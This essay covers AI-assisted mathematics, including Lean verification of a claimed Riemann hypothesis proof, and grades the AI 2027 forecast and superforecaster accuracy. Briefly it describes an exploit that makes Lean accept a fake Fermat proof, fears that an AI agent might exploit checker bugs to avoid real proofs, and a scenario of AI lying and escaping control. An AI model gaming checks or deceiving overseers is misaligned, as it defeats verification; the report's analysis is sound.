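By February 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, Howlett reported. Most of that help was again literature search, though in at least two cases a model had written an original proof with little human input. Howlett judged that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". A group of mathematicians had just challenged AI systems to prove ten of their own unpublished results. One of them, Lauren Williams, complained that a model would confidently write out a solution about 90% of the time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the entries and found most of them bogus.

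Three months later an internal OpenAI model settled a problem that mathematicians did consider major. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in an evenly spaced row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement would do much better than this as *n* grows, and that the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every positive $\varepsilon$ once *n* is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

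Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that May. Mathematicians have always checked one another this way, and it worked here because the proof was short enough for them to read, at 18 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that when he heard about the counterexample, he first asked whether anyone had put it into Lean, which nobody had yet done.

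### Seventeen million lines of code

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice only a computer can do it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

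A written proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but a formal proof can use only theorems that already exist as code. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the 18 pages on unit distances later took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's standard library.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The inputs at which it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have a real part of one half:

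$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Thousands of published results had assumed the Riemann hypothesis without proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 17 million lines of code and no comments. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Suspicion was reasonable, because somebody announces a proof of the hypothesis every year and almost all of these proofs are wrong, and because Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before.

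Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published a guide to such announcements on his blog, Xena. The post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't check whether the author meant that statement. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the coded statement would be false.

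More often, the code covers less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Longer statements are also harder to check. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

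The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a definition that specialists had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints the two-line definition in full. It matches the formula above, with an extra condition to exclude *s* = 1, where the zeta function goes to infinity. Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a much broader claim.

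Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which is not trivial to check for a library this size. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines earlier in 2026, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled the Riemann files on the day Alpöge released them. By the next day dozens of people had done the same, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

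Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem, so Buzzard also asks whether it proves the one its author stated. A line anywhere in the 175,187 files could redefine a key term and make a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, then compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both found the statements identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib in use was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

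Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the computer security firm Trail of Bits, shows how a proof could do this. Lean has a function for cutting a piece out of a string of text. If someone requested a piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty string, while the compiled program returned the entire text. The firm used both results to prove in Lean that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the firm could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual signs that a proof is valid.

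The kernel was not at fault. A routine command exposed the trick by listing the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof depends on. A normal Lean proof needs at most three standard axioms, but this one had a fourth, which amounted to trusting the compiled program. The Riemann proof depends only on the standard three.

Bugs in the kernel are a more serious worry. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to fear an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. The main defence is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people, because they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can never accept a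 false theorem.

Sutherland's log gives the times of the checks on 20 November, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

| Time | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel accepts every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda, an independent kernel written in the language Rust, accepts the full proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the full proof and confirms that the statements match |
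| about 21:55 | lean4lean, another independent kernel, accepts every file |

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks the same day.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic proof. Readers do not have to take the results on trust, however, because Sutherland published the files, logs and commands. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check, which took him under four minutes on a large machine.

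### A human proof on the same day

Just after 18:00 UTC on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a different proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil (2026) explains in *Hurried Announcement* that Alessandro Masullo wrote it entirely without AI, and that Brian Conrad, a colleague whose judgement Vakil trusts, had studied it closely for months and it was "so far looking good". *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for 12 years. Vakil had hoped to bring him to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it, but after Alpöge's release it seemed best to publish the draft at once.

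The manuscript was 940 pages long. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added a note about eight hours later saying that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The argument may still be repairable, and Masullo had not chosen to publish it in that state. But the reports show that a capable reader can spend months on a long written proof and still miss problems in it.

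The important difference between the two proofs was that one was in Lean and the other was in prose. AI systems also write faulty prose proofs. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Adding code to a written proof does not necessarily verify the written argument, because the code may prove the theorem in another way. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof. The theorem can still be right in such a case, but the Lean check provides no evidence for the written argument.

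### What the 2025 blunder could and could not predict

Weil's post was a reason to be wary of AI companies' announcements about mathematics. It was evidence that an executive might repeat a colleague's result without understanding it, and that nobody at the company would stop him. But it was weak evidence about what AI systems could do a year later, because GPT-5 had done the literature search well and the mistake was in how the search was described. Alpöge's announcement came from a different company, involved a different model and included code that strangers could check.

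Suppose that one in 1,000 announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right, and that a wrong proof would pass all the checks described above one time in a million. By Bayes' rule, passing the checks raises the odds that the proof is right from 1:999 to about 1,000:1, a probability of 99.9%. If a reader who remembers 2025 starts out ten times more suspicious, at 1 in 10,000, the probability is still 99%. Against evidence this strong, doubts about the company's reputation or the timing of its stock-market debut make little difference. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

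AI's record in mathematics had also changed within the year, faster than most forecasters had expected. Bloom, who had exposed the mistake in 2025, said in November 2026 that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim.

### What the checks leave open

A Lean check would not have caught Weil's mistake. If GPT-5 had translated the 1961 solution of problem 1043 into Lean, the code could have passed all four of Buzzard's tests, but the claim that GPT-5 had solved a "previously unsolved" problem would still have been false. People have to search the literature to find out whether a result is new. The Riemann hypothesis was so famous that nobody could have overlooked an earlier proof of it.

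Credit is hard to settle for a similar reason. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, but the code does not record which of them thought of what. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which means many other people share the credit.

A formal proof also does not explain why a theorem is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, listed three AI-assisted results that mathematicians announced on 20 November in order of how "digested" they were. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as code. Three days later Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

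Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives human readers a 265-page working guide, though the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed every check the next day, including a full run of Comparator with six kernels.

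Some mathematicians remain uneasy about relying on a check alone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not studied the proofs himself. People accept nearly everything they know about mathematics on authority too. But with Lean, a doubter can rerun the check or write another checker without the years of training needed to judge the argument.

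People can rarely check claims about AI this well. People with no stake in Alpöge's proof had already written an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib. Checking the proof was far easier than finding it, and the result did not depend on who ran the check. The claim that an AI system "can do an accountant's job" has none of these advantages. Somebody has to decide which tasks make up the job and what counts as doing them properly, and a company can make both decisions after seeing the results.

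Even a perfect check of a proof shows only that a system succeeded once, with whatever help it had. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through repeated rounds of expert work, so the proof is not evidence that Claude could have managed alone. It is even weaker evidence of abilities outside mathematics, where a system often has no reliable way to discard its wrong answers. To measure how often models succeed on hard mathematics, the research institute Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 important Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. It gave five leading models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68.

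## The AI 2027 scenario and its record so far

Until a forecast's dates pass, people can only compare its early steps with events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) allows an unusually close comparison because it gives months and numbers for most of its forecast. Published on 3 April 2025, it tells the story of OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds superintelligence. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

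In the story, the first AI agents struggle with simple errands in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI assistants let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. China puts its AI research under central control that summer, and in February 2027 it steals one of OpenBrain's best models. A month later, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a "superhuman coder", which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research accelerates, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and one in which people slow AI development and survive.

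Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. They and three colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that on the large questions they tried to pick the outcome they thought most likely.

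Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he foresaw American limits on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander lists its errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. For example, the export limits came in 2022 instead of 2024, and an expected rise in AI-written propaganda did not happen. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but these errors are reasonable for a five-year forecast.

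### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, meaning a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction for that year, but the median forecasts, the dates by which AGI was thought as likely as not to have arrived, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

For example, suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over all later years and "never". Their best guess for a single year is 2027, though they think AGI probably won't arrive then. The total probability is only 42% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029.

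In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared its old most likely year with its new median. The comparison made its change of mind look bigger than it was. The project admits that it had not reported the medians prominently, and naming a scenario after a year invites this confusion. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

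### How METR measures a time horizon

Everything in the scenario's last year follows from the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's programmers thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. The main evidence for when it would arrive came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour, even if the agent itself needs only minutes.

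METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025, according to titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. For a steady doubling time *T*, the horizon after a time *t* is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting value. In early 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 668 times as long, or about 9.4 doublings away. At seven months each, those doublings take five and a half years and end in the summer of 2030. At three and a half months each, they end in late 2027. METR itself warned that the faster trend might be a one-time gain from new training methods. The fast trend has held since. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it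 at 4.5.

However, a horizon of one month would not necessarily mean that AI could replace programmers. The people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the code they were working on, so a comparison with experts on familiar work would give shorter horizons. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to test the answer, which much real work lacks. Nobody knows what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland estimated ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who built the forecasting model with him, estimated a month and a half. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed for a similar milestone from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him.

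By August the team was less confident in the measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now give more weight to uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but harder to measure.

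### A curve that reaches infinity

The blogger titotal is a computational physicist who read the forecast's code as well as its text. The authors had given roughly 40% of their probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and so on. If $\alpha$ is the fraction by which each doubling shrinks, infinitely many doublings take only

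$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + T_0(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}$$

With $T_0$ at 4.5 months and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in 45 months, whatever the horizon was at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

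The superexponential curve can be useful without holding forever, as titotal accepts, and the model stops using it once the time horizon is long enough. But the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks was a guess, and the original model included no uncertainty about it. The other main curve, labelled "exponential", was not exponential, because the code added a speed-up from AI doing AI research. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the increase was between 3% and 30%.

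The authors preferred the second version of the model, for which they fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. But the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement instead of the fitted curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that judgement has to fill the gaps where data are missing, and that a flawed public model is better than none. They also argued that going from a 100-year task to a 1,000-year task is probably easier than going from one day to ten, so doublings in task length would eventually speed up. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a response to the dispute, agrees with them on one point, that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

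A closer match would have done little to support the forecast. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Both matched the data about equally well, so the forecast depended on its authors' intuition about the shape of the curve. Lifland agreed that the number of parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

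The model had not produced the graph that most people saw. Lifland told titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out two early AI models and showed the newest with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander had called a version of it AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted a new result, describing it as consistent with the graph. The two lead forecasters apologised and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They also dropped one of their arguments for the speeding-up curve after titotal showed that it counted against the curve.

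### Grading by pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It estimates a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

The scenario gives a stock-market value for the leading company. OpenAI was private, so its value came from investors' deals. It was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so it grew at roughly 42% of the scenario's pace (2.5 divided by 6). Lifland gave the team's own figure as 44% in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

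The multiplier can then be applied to the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the run from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends at the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so the run begins in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported an overall result of 65% in February 2026. The authors could have reported a higher figure, since the mean over all 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. A footnote explains that seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less telling than what AI could do, so they averaged within categories first. This lowered the result to between 58% and 66%.

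| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |

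SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and by mid-2025 models had made about a fifth of the gain it predicted. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. In a survey, they predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Lower scores than forecast are therefore weak evidence against the early dates.

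The scenario did best on revenue. The same surveyed forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario's figure was only slightly too low. Revenue is also harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers have to pay.

The grade for the time-horizon prediction depends on which forecast is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. The authors report both figures. A strict grader would use 0.66, since readers in April 2025 had seen the graph but not the simulation run.

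The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which a critic on Second Thoughts considered the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo answered that the team had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so it was lower than forecast throughout but grew at about the expected rate. That is a fair explanation of the low grade, but it also means that when the team published the scenario, it was wrong about the current size of the speed-up, which drives the story.

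In July 2026 they added a note that the overall pace looked more like 75%. The August update gave 70–90%, but the two gradings are not directly comparable. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had by then removed the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the missed one for SWE-bench Verified.

An AI specialist in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has also tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year. He uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves every status change himself. In 2026 he rated 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind, with 13 still emerging and 9 not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, but only the 14 confirmed predictions count as hits, because "on track" is a judgement about something that has not happened yet. He noticed that dangers were arriving earlier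 than general ability. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of unknown security holes about a year before the scenario's AI was due to gain comparable skill.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors have published their forecasts often enough that anyone can follow how they have changed. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder.

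| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

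Lifland moved his date to 2033 partly because of corrections to the model, and partly because a METR study suggested that AI tools had helped programmers less than people thought. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier, because time horizons had kept growing fast and many programmers had started using coding agents. They also moved their AGI dates earlier by about a year and a half.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly thanks to AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.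 All of the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AGI in their strict sense will arrive before 2028.

If a rival model had given that speed-up a 40% chance, the odds would have shifted tenfold towards the rival, so the miss is a good reason to distrust the August model. The authors list possible explanations but admit that they could not reach strong conclusions. One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, uses only the runs of the August model that match the faster progress. These are its most extreme runs, and they are a poor guide when the model has just failed. Simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, deserve more weight.

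The 1.7 is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The speed-up of AI research had the worst grade in February, but by November a closely related measure was furthest ahead of schedule. Part of that change is real progress, and part probably reflects how hard the speed-up is to measure.

### Learning from evidence or protection from it

The revisions are respectable by Lakatos's test if the scenario also predicted surprising facts. Its revenue forecast counts, since other forecasters missed the scale of the growth. Its section on early 2026 was also titled "Coding Automation", and coding agents did spread rapidly that winter. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

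The way the authors revised their forecasts also counts in their favour. They give a date and a reason for each change, and the changes go in both directions. In 2025 they moved their dates later, even though earlier dates would have kept their famous scenario on schedule, and they changed their model in response to a hostile critic. People trying to shield a theory would be unlikely to announce that their model had given a probability under 4% to what they now believe is happening.

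A sceptic can still find a protective belt around the forecast, because the multiplier treats every shortfall as a delay. If AI never learned to do research, the pace would fall and the predicted dates would move later, but the calculation would never show that the scenario was wrong. The forecasters do assess separately whether events are following the scenario at all, but they make that judgement themselves. China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, for example, and this miss does not lower the percentage. The largest numerical error in August was about public concern. After a survey showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI, the forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, a defence an astrologer could also offer for a failed horoscope.

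Their dates have also become harder to refute. Since August they have forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they could attribute a missed date to a government-ordered pause. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so hardly any outcome would have counted against it. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which is much easier to prove wrong.

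On balance the authors are learning, and they have published the misses that a sceptic would use against them. Their condition about pauses is reasonable for a group that campaigns for one. But revising their forecasts honestly does not make the dates reliable. The first model predicted progress that was too fast, and its successor predicted progress that was too slow. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he had been right to distrust the first model's early dates, and by November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Forecasts that move by several years within months are weak evidence for any particular year. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the authors will have missed a forecast that all of them made.

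### The extinction ending

A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario combines two stories. In the first, AI improves along familiar trends until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work and its own development. Evidence that the first is accurate does not establish the second. The blog's author argued that rival views of AI's future lead to broadly similar predictions for the period before very capable systems exist. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, if people make the effort to collect it.

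The ending in which humanity dies is even further from anything the authors have graded. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if it arrives, so the chance of both is 2%. Rapid growth in revenue and benchmark scores might reasonably raise the 20% to 40%, and the product to 4%. That growth is no reason to change the 10%, because customers would pay just as much for AI that later escapes control as for AI that doesn't. In Bayesian terms, the growth has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two endings.

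Only evidence about AI systems' goals, and whether developers can correct them, would change that 10%. Such evidence can be ambiguous. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers train their model to be honest and then catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become honest or better at lying.

Lifland estimated a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% that AIs will develop the particular goals described in the scenario. Extinction could still be more likely than that, because many other goals could also conflict with human survival.

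## Superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders compared

The AI 2027 forecasts come from a few people who share one detailed view of the future, and other groups might do better. Superforecasters have good records on other subjects, AI researchers know the technology firsthand, and company leaders see new models before the public does. Organisers of tournaments and surveys have collected dated forecasts from superforecasters and researchers for years. Leaders make theirs in speeches and interviews, so anyone grading those forecasts has to choose which ones to count.

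### The 2022 tournament

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term goes back to a four-year contest on geopolitical and economic questions that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how the political scientist Philip Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online and put the best 2% in teams, which beat professional intelligence analysts. But superforecasters proved themselves on a particular kind of question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions have to be clear-cut, such as whether a country will enter a recession next year, and real problems are usually messier.

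From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock heads, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of human extinction by 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups argued and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

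Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that after four months of argument neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four about AI. One asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI system reached gold level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. The other three asked about AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).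 Both groups expected lower scores than AI systems achieved on all three.

### Scoring one surprise and a hundred questions

The Brier score turns misses like these into numbers. For a yes-or-no question, it is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both groups would have done far better by tossing a coin.

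The table treats all four questions as yes-or-no forecasts of what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Their Brier score | Experts' probability | Their Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

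The Olympiad result alone doesn't show that superforecasters know nothing about AI. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% still happen about once in 43 times. And when an event happens, the best Brier score goes to whoever gave it the highest probability, however bad their reasons. A crank who had been 99% sure of Olympiad gold every year since 1990 would have beaten everyone in the tournament on the 2025 result.

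Over many questions the crank's advantage disappears. If an event's true chance is *q*, the average score for stating *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so the score rewards honest forecasts in the long run.

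Suppose superforecasters gave each of a hundred unrelated events a 2.3% chance, while experts gave each an 8.6% chance. If two of the events happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.020 and the experts' would be 0.024, where lower is better. If nine happened, the superforecasters would average 0.086 and the experts 0.082. The superforecasters would score better if up to five events happened, and the experts if six or more did. We can't tell from a single question whether two or nine such events in a hundred would happen.

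The four AI questions are better evidence than one, but less than four times as good. By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result shifts the odds towards the experts' view by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). Multiplying the factors for all four questions gives about 65, but that is valid only if the results were independent. They probably had a common cause, because language models improved faster than people expected at nearly everything. If so, the combined factor is much nearer to 4 than to 65.

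### What a good record is worth

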